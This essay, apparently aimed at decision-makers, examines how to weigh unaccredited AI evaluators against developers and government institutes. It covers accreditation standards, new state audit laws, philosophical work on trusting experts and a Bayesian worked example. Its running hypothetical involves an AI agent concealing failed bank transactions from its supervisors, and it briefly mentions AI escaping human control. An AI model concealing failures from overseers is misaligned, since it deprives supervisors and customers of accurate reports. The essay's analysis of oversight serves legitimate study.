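# How decision-makers should weigh unaccredited evaluators against official sources on AI risk

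## Who assesses AI risk, and what does accreditation mean?

AI risk assessment examines what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the system's safeguards work. AI developers do much of this work themselves. Outsiders also evaluate, audit and verify the systems, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups these activities as third-party assessment. In older fields, such as food testing or lift safety, a buyer or regulator can ask for a report from an accredited assessor, meaning one whose competence an authorised body has checked. Almost no accredited assessors exist for the dangers of the most advanced AI models, so governments and company boards have to weigh reports from people whose competence nobody has formally examined.

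Suppose a bank's board must decide whether to let an AI agent move money between accounts. A small nonprofit evaluator reports that in its tests the model sometimes hid failed transactions from the people supervising it. The developer answers that the behaviour was rare, that engineers have corrected it, and that the model is safe to use. No accredited laboratory has tested the model for concealment, and the board could not find one to do so before launch. A minister who wants to use the same model in a benefits agency would have the same evidence. Credentials will not settle the matter for either of them, but they can still ask what each source could observe and what accreditation would have added.

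### Four kinds of source

The developer's answer is a self-report, an AI company's published account of its own models, safeguards or incidents. The usual form is the system card, a document that comes out with a new model and sets out test results and known faults. Nobody can see more than the developer. Its staff can inspect the training data, the model's internal workings, versions that never reached the public, and the logs of what the model did while employees were using it. Readers get whatever part of this the company puts on paper. As Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out, public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, whether the result holds under other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. (Some of these authors work for evaluators that could gain business from the audits they recommend.)

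Government institutes test models with public money and public authority. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both have tested leading companies' models before release, and both can consult government colleagues with classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks, which no private evaluator can do freely. However, they depend on the companies' consent for early access. Fortune (2026) described the pre-release review under President Trump's June 2026 order as a voluntary collaboration with developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A leaked draft had proposed 90 days for the review, but according to PPC Land, the signed order allows 30.

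The nonprofit in the bank's case is an unaccredited evaluator, an organisation that tests AI systems or company practices without formal recognition of its competence. Two of the best known are METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own, and Apollo Research, founded in London, which tests whether models deceive the people who run them. Such a group's access depends on the developer. It may get the same access as any paying customer, or an early version of the model. The few embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, may see almost as much as an employee does. Brundage and colleagues found that companies usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely learn, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

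Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much an outside assessor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of practice in January 2026, the assessor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. The second level requires more non-public information and an examination of the company as a whole. An assessor could rule out that the company had deceived it about something important only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. A board should therefore bear in mind that even a well-placed evaluator's report rests partly on what the developer told the evaluator.

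Monitors have no privileged access. They compare successive versions of companies' safety policies, read court filings, job advertisements and building permits, study satellite images of data centres, and try out models as ordinary customers. They need nobody's permission to publish, and readers can often check the evidence themselves. A monitor might notice that the bank's supplier had deleted a promise to test for concealment from its safety policy, but could not tell from outside whether staff still run the test. Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to track from public evidence, and Brundage and colleagues stress that these can also cause harm.

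### How accreditation works

Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that an assessor is competent to do a defined kind of assessment. It applies to the assessor, not the product. The authorised body is usually national, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom. The United States has several, including the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, run by NIST, which also houses CAISI. Accreditation bodies must meet their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and they examine one another under international agreements so that a laboratory's accreditation in one country can be recognised in others.

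Two other standards from the same family are relevant to AI assessors. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing and calibration laboratories. ISO/IEC 17020 applies to inspection bodies, which examine a product, process or installation and decide, often by professional judgement, whether it meets requirements. A team that runs several hundred fixed hacking tasks on a model and reports the score is doing something like laboratory testing. It is acting more like an inspection body when it reads a company's risk report, interviews its staff and decides whether the reasoning is sound. Many AI evaluators do both, and accreditation for one would not extend to the other.

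Suppose the nonprofit wanted accreditation as a testing laboratory. It would first define a scope, which lists the exact tests and methods it wants recognised. The accreditation body would then send a team that includes someone with technical knowledge of the field. The team would read the written procedures, check that staff are trained for the tests they run, and ask for validation, meaning evidence that each method measures what the laboratory says it measures. It would also ask how large the uncertainty in a result is and how the laboratory worked it out. The team would watch staff carry out a test, trace some old reports back to the raw records, and examine how the organisation handles complaints and pressure from clients. Where other laboratories do the same work, the applicant would normally join a proficiency test, in which several laboratories measure the same item and compare results.

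After the applicant corrects the faults the visitors found, people who took no part in the visit decide whether to accredit it. If they do, the accreditation body publishes the scope of the accreditation. It then makes repeat visits, completes a full reassessment cycle at least every five years, and can suspend or withdraw accreditation at any point.

An inspection body goes through much the same process, with more attention to independence and to the judgement of individual inspectors. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 has one category for bodies that are independent of everyone with a stake in what they inspect, and another for inspection departments that belong to a larger organisation and serve only that organisation. An AI company's internal inspection team could in principle apply under the second category, so accreditation does not prove independence. It does not prove accuracy either,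 and evidence on whether accredited assessors are accurate has to come from fields that have long had them.

### Certification, licensing and registration

"Accredited", "certified", "licensed" and "registered" mean different things, though people use them almost interchangeably. A decision-maker who sees one of these words in a supplier's brochure needs to know which check it refers to.

| Term | What it applies to | What it establishes | Example in AI |
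|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An assessor | An authorised body has checked the assessor's competence for a defined scope | California's planned designation of verification organisations comes close |
| Certification | A product, system or organisation | An assessor states that it meets a standard | A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation |
| Licensing | A person or firm | The state permits the holder to do the work, usually on conditions | Virginia is studying licences for AI auditors |
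| Registration | A person or firm | The holder's name and details are on an official list | California's registry of AI auditors, due by 2029 |

Accredited assurance for AI exists in a limited sense. A firm can be accredited to audit management systems and then certify an AI company under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers policies, responsibilities and how an organisation reviews its own risks. Such a certificate may well be worth having, but the bank's board would not learn from it how often the model hides a failed transaction.

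Official status is separate from accreditation. The UK institute and CAISI are official sources because governments created them and they speak with that authority, whether or not an accreditation body has assessed them. Many state forensic laboratories have both kinds of standing, since they are official and also hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for particular tests. But a board that treats a government institute's report as if it came from an accredited laboratory is assuming a check on methods that official status does not include. A board can just as easily make the opposite mistake of treating a private laboratory's accreditation for one narrow test as authority to speak for a government.

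### Why AI is hard to accredit for

An accreditation body can only assess whether an evaluator is competent at a defined task, and AI testing has few settled methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology observes that it remains difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. Governments have started to write methods down. *Best Practice* is guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators define what they mean to measure before they begin, check automatic grading against human judgement on a sample, and record every change they make to a test.

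The guidance covers only automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It concentrates on evaluators who reuse existing tests. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of whether a model gives people real help with a dangerous task, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out the interpretation of results. The nonprofit's finding about hidden transactions falls outside the guidance on two counts, because it concerns an agent and how that agent tends to behave. Many of the warnings that would matter most to a government also fall outside it.

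AI models also change quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting the model and the software around it. Accreditation bodies can partly allow for this by granting flexible scopes, which let a laboratory update its methods without a fresh application each time. Even so, an AI laboratory might stay accredited for years while its finding about any one model went out of date in a month.

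Brundage and colleagues recommend a dedicated accreditation programme for AI auditors, with tiers and specialities. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors" that would sit above the programme and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants who audit companies listed in the United States. Both were proposals in January 2026, and legislators took up parts of the idea later that year.

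### What the law provides for

California has gone furthest towards recognising assessors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk as "independent verification organisations". Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Verifiers may charge those companies market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also set out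 how it will suspend or remove verifiers, for instance over false statements or cybersecurity lapses.

This is accreditation under another name, though it is separate from the ISO system. The agency must have its application requirements, criteria and removal procedures ready by 1 January 2028, but the law sets no date for a first designation. It therefore requires less than Stan (2026) suggested in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, which described the bill as requiring the state to certify verifiers by January 2028. The law does not require developers to hire a verifier and gives them only a modest incentive to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

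Its companion, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors, which the same agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines the term as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon would not obviously count if it were not done for compliance.

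Registrants must file their contact details, any accreditations they hold, the standards they apply, and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. They may not audit their own work, must keep records for ten years, and must state in their reports what they could not examine. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register, but it does not test their competence before registering them, and its website must state that registration is not an endorsement. This kind of registration is like a licence in that nobody may practise without it. It is weak evidence of skill, although the filings will give sceptical readers something to check.

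Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) dates the signing to 6 July, and Latham & Watkins (2026) dates it to 7 July. Both law firms describe the act as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement begins a year later and applies to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later violations.

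The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that left the chamber where the bill began, requires the developer to hire a third-party auditor each year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with frontier-model safety specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though this may be limited to the company's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

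These reports have two limits. The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law's requirements, above all its own published safety framework, and a company could comply fully with a weak framework. The audit clause also specifies no accreditation and names no body to decide whether competence has been "demonstrated", so the developer decides in the first instance. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) presents the statute as describing a profession that does not exist. That is a columnist's phrasing, but the dates partly support it, because Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria for verifiers are due and a year before California must open its register.

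Virginia has so far ordered only a study. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license AI auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition says it expects a bill early in 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators in Illinois and California, so its timetable may be optimistic.

The European Union's AI Act uses notified bodies, which are assessors that a national authority has examined and reported to the European Commission. A body applying for this status can present an accreditation certificate as proof of competence. Notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems and AI in products that already needed outside assessment, such as medical devices. For most other uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, providers assess their own systems. The European standards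 organisations CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 for the technical standards behind these assessments.

Notified bodies have no role in the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which most warnings concern. The Commission's AI Office supervises those models with advice from a scientific panel, and Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. When the panel alerts the AI Office to a dangerous model, the warning is official, but the experts were chosen for their individual knowledge and nobody has assessed them as a laboratory. The EU's code of practice for these models does require tests to have much the same qualities an accreditation assessor would look for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that evaluations must show internal validity, external validity (the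 result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

At the federal level, the United States has only a promise, signed on 29 September 2026 by President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its name as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to set up internal controls, to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and to create board committees to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the steps are voluntary, that Trump called them "morally binding", and that the text leaves room to make them law later.

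The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is still no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A month earlier, Desai (2026) had asked in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is a fair question to put to a supplier. A board that learns in January 2027 that its AI supplier has hired an external auditor will still have to judge whether that auditor is any good.

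## How can a non-expert tell which expert to trust?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The bank's board has a similar problem. The nonprofit and the developer disagree about whether the model still hides failed transactions, and the directors know too little about AI to judge for themselves who is right.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls a non-expert's choice between rival experts the novice/two-expert problem. The novice either has no opinions on the subject or has too little confidence in them to use them to judge the experts' claims. A specialist can check a colleague's claim against what she already knows, but the novice has to look for evidence about the experts themselves. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see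 the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

The novice is looking for expertise, but someone can have a reputation for expertise without being an expert. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a field and the skill to answer new questions in it.

### What a novice can check

Goldman divides experts' statements into exoteric ones, which a novice can check, and esoteric ones, which a novice cannot. Some esoteric statements use words the novice does not understand, but others are in plain language. A bank director could understand the sentence "The model hides failures because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks" but could not confirm it. "The nonprofit tested the version we are about to buy" is exoteric, because a director can ask both sides for the version number.

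A non-expert is likely to be unable to judge whether most of the premises in an expert's argument are true. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use instead, without claiming the list is complete: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

### Arguments

A board can ask the nonprofit and the developer to answer each other in writing. The directors can rarely judge the arguments directly, but Goldman thinks they can learn something from how the exchange goes. Suppose the nonprofit answers every objection, while the developer never addresses the point that the fault came back after the repair. The directors still cannot tell whether the nonprofit's answers are correct, but they have some reason to think it knows the subject better. Goldman calls this advantage in the exchange dialectical superiority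 and treats it as an inconclusive sign of expertise.

He warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that someone has practised. Thomas Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, doubts that performance in debate has any substantial weight. He gives the example of a German television talk show in January 2019, where a lung specialist and an epidemiologist argued about whether nitrogen oxides, which diesel cars emit, harm people at concentrations around the legal limit. The lung specialist was quick-witted and appealed to common sense, while the epidemiologist argued awkwardly and cited study after study. Both were professors, and the audience did not know whom to believe. Wikipedia would have shown them that the epidemiologist did research on nitrogen oxides and that the lung specialist, a hospital director, did not. Written answers would remove some of the advantage of being quick-witted,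 though a large company can still hire better writers than a small nonprofit.

### Agreement and credentials

A minister could ask whether other evaluators have found the same fault. Goldman shows that a second opinion adds nothing if its author would have been just as likely to agree with the first if it were wrong, so the minister should find out whether the second group ran its own tests or only read the first group's report. Even separate tests can share a weakness, such as when both groups use the same public set of tasks.

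Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. An institution awards a credential when it judges that the candidate has mastered the methods and accepts the facts it considers fundamental. A board can look up an evaluator's degrees, past work and publications, and check whether the scope of any accreditation covers the test in question.

A credential can mislead if it is in a neighbouring subject, as the lung specialist's was. An expert can also keep a credential after losing the good judgement it once reflected. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Sometimes a whole profession has less expertise than its credentials imply. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that this was true of mental health professionals, who had plenty of credentials but much less demonstrable expertise.

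### Interests and biases

An expert's interests are often easier to find out about than their skill. A board can ask who paid for an evaluation, whether the developer could stop its publication, and whether the evaluator sells a remedy for the problem it found. Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap does not show how many of the favourable conclusions were wrong, since companies may have sponsored studies of drugs they already expected to do well.

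This kind of evidence helps most when only one side has an interest. In the bank's case both do, since the developer wants to sell the model and the nonprofit may find it easier to raise money after an alarming result. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because novices can hardly detect them. Researchers who compete for funding may habitually overstate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and a novice would not discover this by asking another researcher in the same field.

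### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who cannot judge an expert's present claims may still be able to judge past ones, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can evaluate it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can) at another. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, a novice can infer that this person has knowledge or methods that other people lack.

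Non-experts can also judge a repair by its result. A car owner may not know what is wrong with the engine, but can tell whether it runs after the mechanic has finished. Success is unlikely to be luck when the expert had to choose among thousands of possible answers. Goldman adds that once novices have identified a few real experts by their results, they can give some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

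Unlike the other four kinds of evidence, a track record is a comparison of what the expert said with what happened, and a novice can sometimes make that comparison without taking anyone's word for it. If the nonprofit predicts that the model will conceal about one failed transfer in 200 when an account is locked, the bank can lock dummy accounts, have the model attempt transfers, and count how many failures it conceals. One correct prediction would not prove much, but a dozen on different systems would be hard to dismiss.

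Judging evaluators by their track records requires deciding what counts as a success, which is often hard. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, not that the old ones needed replacing. AI warnings often present the same problem. If an evaluator reports a danger, the developer adds a safeguard and nothing goes wrong, the evaluator may have prevented an accident or raised a false alarm. The evaluator and developer will probably disagree about which. Evaluators also choose which of their past predictions to advertise, so a board should ask for all of them, including the ones that failed. Formal scoring methods can make the comparison fairer, but they still require agreement about what happened.

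Past questions may also differ from the present one. An evaluator who has correctly predicted how well models write software may be no better than average at predicting whether models deceive people. Differences in difficulty can also distort comparisons between evaluators. Huang notes in *Track Records* that a top scientist who takes on only extremely difficult questions may have a worse record than a less able colleague.

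Huang also shows that track records can mislead even when they are public and undisputed. In a computer simulation, scientists estimated how often a coin lands heads. Each tossed it once a round and updated their estimate, some more carefully than others. When they worked alone, the scientists with the best records were increasingly the ones with the most accurate beliefs. When they also borrowed opinions from colleagues with good records, the group became less accurate on average, and a good record became a much weaker guide to who was right. Some scientists had led early on by luck, others moved towards their views, and soon everyone's predictions were too similar for the records to separate good judges from bad ones.

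Accuracy improved greatly when the simulated scientists waited 50 rounds before consulting one another, but real decision-makers often cannot wait that long. The simulation is very simple, and Huang discusses a similar model in which people learned more slowly whom to trust and did well. Still, the simulation gives a board reason to be careful with an evaluator whose fame rests on one early success, particularly if other evaluators have since adopted its methods.

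Track records are least useful for judging predictions about an event that has never happened. Suppose a certain kind of AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of occurring each year. Someone who announces every January that it will not happen has about a 90% chance of a perfect record after ten years (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Someone who correctly warned each year that the risk was 1% would have no success to point to. Years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence of which of them understands the danger.

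A minister can ask both sides for predictions about smaller things that will happen soon, such as what testers should find in the next model if the danger is real and what they should find if it is not. The minister can also check whether the developer later confirmed the faults that this evaluator reported. A non-expert can verify these answers within months, and an evaluator that gets them right deserves more trust about the mechanism it describes. A non-expert still cannot verify the step from concealed bank transfers to a catastrophe, and success on the smaller predictions only partly supports it.

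### Anderson's criteria

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust. Her criteria are expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility, by which she means a willingness to answer to others who know the subject. She also offers ways to check whether trustworthy experts agree.

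She ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople, through scientists trained in other fields, to researchers who are active, influential and finally leaders in the field itself. The weight of testimony should rise steeply over the top three levels. This ranking works well for climate science, where anyone can look up publications, citations and prizes. It suits AI evaluation less well, because the field is young and much of its work appears in system cards and on evaluators' own websites. A very good tester of AI agents might have no doctorate or journal articles.

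Anderson's signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked or selectively reported data, and repeated misrepresentation of opponents. Signs of irresponsibility include refusing to share data or methods for no good reason, going to the press before making the case to other experts, and repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. In her example of the last, an evolution denier says that no fossils show a transition between species. A palaeontologist describes a series that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the original claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier has not answered.

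A director can apply the same test to the developer. If the nonprofit says that the repair fails during unsupervised overnight runs, and the developer repeats that the fault is fixed without mentioning those runs, the developer has not answered. Other signs need more care. An evaluator may have a good reason to withhold its test questions, since a developer could train the model on them. An evaluator who finds an urgent danger may have to publish before other experts can review the work.

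Anderson looks for consensus in literature reviews, surveys of experts and reports by leading scientific bodies. In one survey she cites, 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to it. She advises laypeople to accept such a consensus despite a few dissenters, and to suspend judgement where there is none. Experts don't agree to a comparable extent about the gravest risks from AI. A minister who suspends judgement about which experts are right still has to decide whether to use an AI model.

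Anderson also concedes that many people who could apply her criteria do not. She describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs of supposed climate authors and listed their strong academic credentials. When the authors said global warming was a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values called them trustworthy and knowledgeable experts, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values agreed. When the same authors said the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86%, respectively. A board could limit this effect by writing down what it expects of an evaluator before it reads the evaluator's conclusion.

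### Judging experts without sharing their expertise

Everyone learns to assess salespeople, politicians and other strangers, and the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the use of this skill on experts ubiquitous discrimination. People who know a particular organisation can also use that knowledge to judge its experts, which Collins and Evans call local discrimination. For example, a procurement officer who has dealt with a supplier for ten years may know how it behaves when something goes wrong. In *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for Australian policy makers, Thomas and Buckmaster (2013) combine this work with questions much like Goldman's. They say each question has weaknesses and recommend using several together.

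Collins and Evans also distinguish people who can do the work of a field (contributory expertise) from people who can only discuss it competently (interactional expertise). Someone can acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time among practitioners. Reading is not a full substitute, because knowledge that comes from a field's literature may miss what the field considers important, according to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the sociologists' book *Rethinking Expertise*. A board that cannot hire someone to build AI evaluations might still find an adviser who can follow what evaluators say and notice when they avoid a question.

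Formal qualifications do not always show who has relevant knowledge. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) describes what happened when fallout from the Chernobyl accident contaminated sheep pastures in Cumbria, in the north of England. Government scientists treated the problem as one of radioactive isotopes, soil and vegetation. The farmers knew how sheep farming worked on those hills, which was also relevant, but the scientists did not at first recognise this as expertise. The bank's payments staff may have similar practical knowledge. They know how a failed transfer normally appears in the accounts and might notice a concealed one before an AI specialist would.

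Collins and colleagues separate the technical side of a public decision from the political side. Experts should settle what is true as far as they can. Elected politicians may then decide against the experts' advice, but they should not misrepresent how strongly the experts agree. On this view, a minister may use the model despite the nonprofit's warning, but may not tell parliament that evaluators found no problem.

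Collins and Evans have since applied their work to the courts, with the law professor David Caudill. *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024) argues that judges should ask what the relevant scientists agree on, rather than assess the science themselves. Whether scientists agree is a social question, which outsiders are better able to answer than a scientific one. Judges also hear experts from many fields over their careers, so the three expect them to become better at recognizing consensus than jurors, who usually do it once. A minister's scientific adviser or the members of a board's risk committee might also improve with practice. However, Caudill, Collins and Evans call for research on how well judges would perform, and practice may teach little to people who seldom find out whether they were right.

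Experts would also argue about whose agreement counts. One critic of the idea asks whether cardiologists or epidemiologists should judge a claim about a drug and heart attacks. For the bank's model, the relevant experts might be machine-learning researchers, security engineers or fraud investigators, and if a board consulted only one of these groups, the answer might depend on which one it chose.

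### The sceptical case

Levy argues that criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's cannot do what these philosophers want. He accepts that reliable experts tend to meet the criteria, that people use them, and that they filter out some bad sources. But Goldman also wanted them to give a novice who does not know whom to trust an independent reason to choose one expert over another. The criteria are also meant to let us distinguish novices who trust well from those who trust badly.

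Levy then argues that applying each criterion takes the expertise the novice lacks. A trained spokesperson can produce convincing rebuttals, so the novice would have to know the subject to tell mastery from rhetoric. Agreement among experts counts as evidence only if they are independent enough, but scientists rightly rely on one another. The right amount of reliance differs between, say, computational linguistics and the study of glaciers, and only insiders know what it is. Both sides in a long dispute usually have impressive credentials, and each can accuse the other of being biased by its interests. They may also disagree about track records. Researchers still dispute whether recessions raise or lower death rates, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count.

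The next premise is that experts who judge questions outside their own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing, are usually unreliable despite their training. A novice who uses these criteria to compare two experts is also judging questions in an unfamiliar field, with even less preparation. Levy says that if we should distrust the conclusions of trespassing experts, we should distrust the novice's for the same reason.

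He concludes that the criteria only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts other institutions will follow the experts those institutions endorse, so both are using credentials. A person who starts out trusting the wrong institutions cannot correct that mistake by applying the criteria more carefully.

Some of the checks do not require expertise in the disputed subject. A juror can find out whether a witness was in the room without knowing who committed the crime. A director can establish whether the nonprofit tested the current version of the model, who paid for the work, and whether an earlier prediction came true. Levy admits that some records are open to anyone, but says that people will already have used them to settle whatever disputes they could. That is plausible for climate change, after decades of argument.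 But AI companies release new models every few months and many evaluators are young organisations, so a board may well be the first to look at a particular record.

Boards and governments can also do more than the ordinary person Levy has in mind. They can run a trial, pay a second laboratory to repeat a test, or make a contract conditional on access to the model's logs. Each of these can let them check a claim that otherwise only experts could assess. The evidence is useful even if it doesn't settle the dispute, as long as it justifies a board in becoming somewhat more or less confident.

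Laypeople still have to start by trusting something. Grundmann suggests that they can reasonably trust science as an institution to select people with at least minimal expertise, and then follow what those people agree on. They should withdraw that trust if they learn that science is not working properly, for instance because it excludes certain views or tolerates fraud. His conditions for this trust include open competition and independence from outside pressure. AI evaluation meets these conditions only partly, since developers decide who may see unreleased models and can influence what evaluators publish.

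The reply therefore works for narrow claims, such as whether this model hides failed transactions, but much less well for broad ones. The dispute over whether a future AI system could escape human control is the lasting kind that Levy describes, with well-qualified people on both sides and little that a minister could check.

### What the debate implies about accreditation

Levy proposes improving the signals that people rely on. As towns grew and buyers no longer knew sellers personally, societies developed regulations, trade associations and stock exchanges so that people could trust strangers. He thinks expertise needs an equivalent. Accreditation is one such mechanism, and it can save each board from investigating every evaluator itself.

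Accreditation is one credential among several. A board that relies on it must judge whether the accreditor can recognise reliable evaluators, instead of judging the evaluator directly. Other accreditation bodies check the accreditor, but the same question applies to them. Trust in accreditation eventually has to rest on results that outsiders can see, such as whether accredited laboratories make fewer mistakes than others.

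Without such results, an accreditor may certify that people have mastered a method that does not work. Grundmann observes that people successfully taught astrology and phrenology (reading character from the shape of the skull) for generations. A panel of phrenologists could have examined candidates strictly and passed only those who measured skulls very consistently. Modern accreditors ask for validation to guard against this, but someone has to judge the evidence, and in AI testing the people qualified to do so mostly come from the same small field as the applicants. If their standing is partly due to early luck, as in Huang's simulation, the accreditor may award credentials partly because of that luck.

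When California designates its first verification organisations, it will have no track record of judging AI auditors. A designation will show that an organisation passed the state's review, which is useful to know, but it will take years to learn whether officials chose well. Until accreditation is available, the lack of it is almost no evidence against an evaluator, since nobody could have obtained it. It would be stronger evidence if a suitable scheme existed and an evaluator that could afford to apply chose not to.

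## How far should a report change a decision-maker's estimate?

Even if the bank's directors decide that the nonprofit is fairly reliable, they still have to work out how much its warning should change their estimate of the danger. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, if they can estimate how common dangerous models are, how often the nonprofit warns about dangerous ones, and how often it warns about safe ones.

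### Bayes' rule in the bank's case

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of models like the one the bank wants are dangerous, meaning they hide failed transactions often enough to cause serious losses. This 5% is the base rate, which is how often something is true before anyone considers the report. The nonprofit warns about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The 10% is its false alarm rate.

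Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous, and the nonprofit warns about 40 of those. It also warns about 95 of the 950 safe models, so 40 of its 135 warnings are correct, or about 30%. The share is this low because safe models are so common that even a 10% false alarm rate produces more false warnings than true ones. A director who knows that the nonprofit catches 80% of dangerous models might have expected a much higher figure.

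The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. In this form, Bayes' rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real. For the nonprofit's warning, it is 80% ÷ 10% = 8. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 19 by 8 gives odds of 8 to 19, which is a probability of 8/27, or about 30%.

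Now suppose the developer reports that its model is dangerous in 30% of dangerous cases. It also does so in 2% of safe cases, perhaps because its staff sometimes misread a test. Otherwise it says the model is safe. An accredited laboratory exists but has not tested the model.

| What the board hears | Chance if dangerous | Chance if safe | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
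| Nonprofit warns | 80% | 10% | 8 | 30% |
| Nonprofit tests and does not warn | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| Developer admits danger | 30% | 2% | 15 | 44% |
| Developer gives reassurance | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 3.6% |
| Accredited laboratory, which has not tested, is silent | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% |

The developer's reassurance hardly changes the estimate, because the developer would probably give it whether or not the model was dangerous. The laboratory's silence does not change it at all. A salesperson could truthfully tell the board that no accredited laboratory has found a fault in the model, but this would also be true of a dangerous model that no laboratory had examined. If the board thought there was an even chance that the laboratory had tested the model as accurately as the nonprofit, under a policy of announcing only faults, its silence would lower the estimate to about 3.2%.

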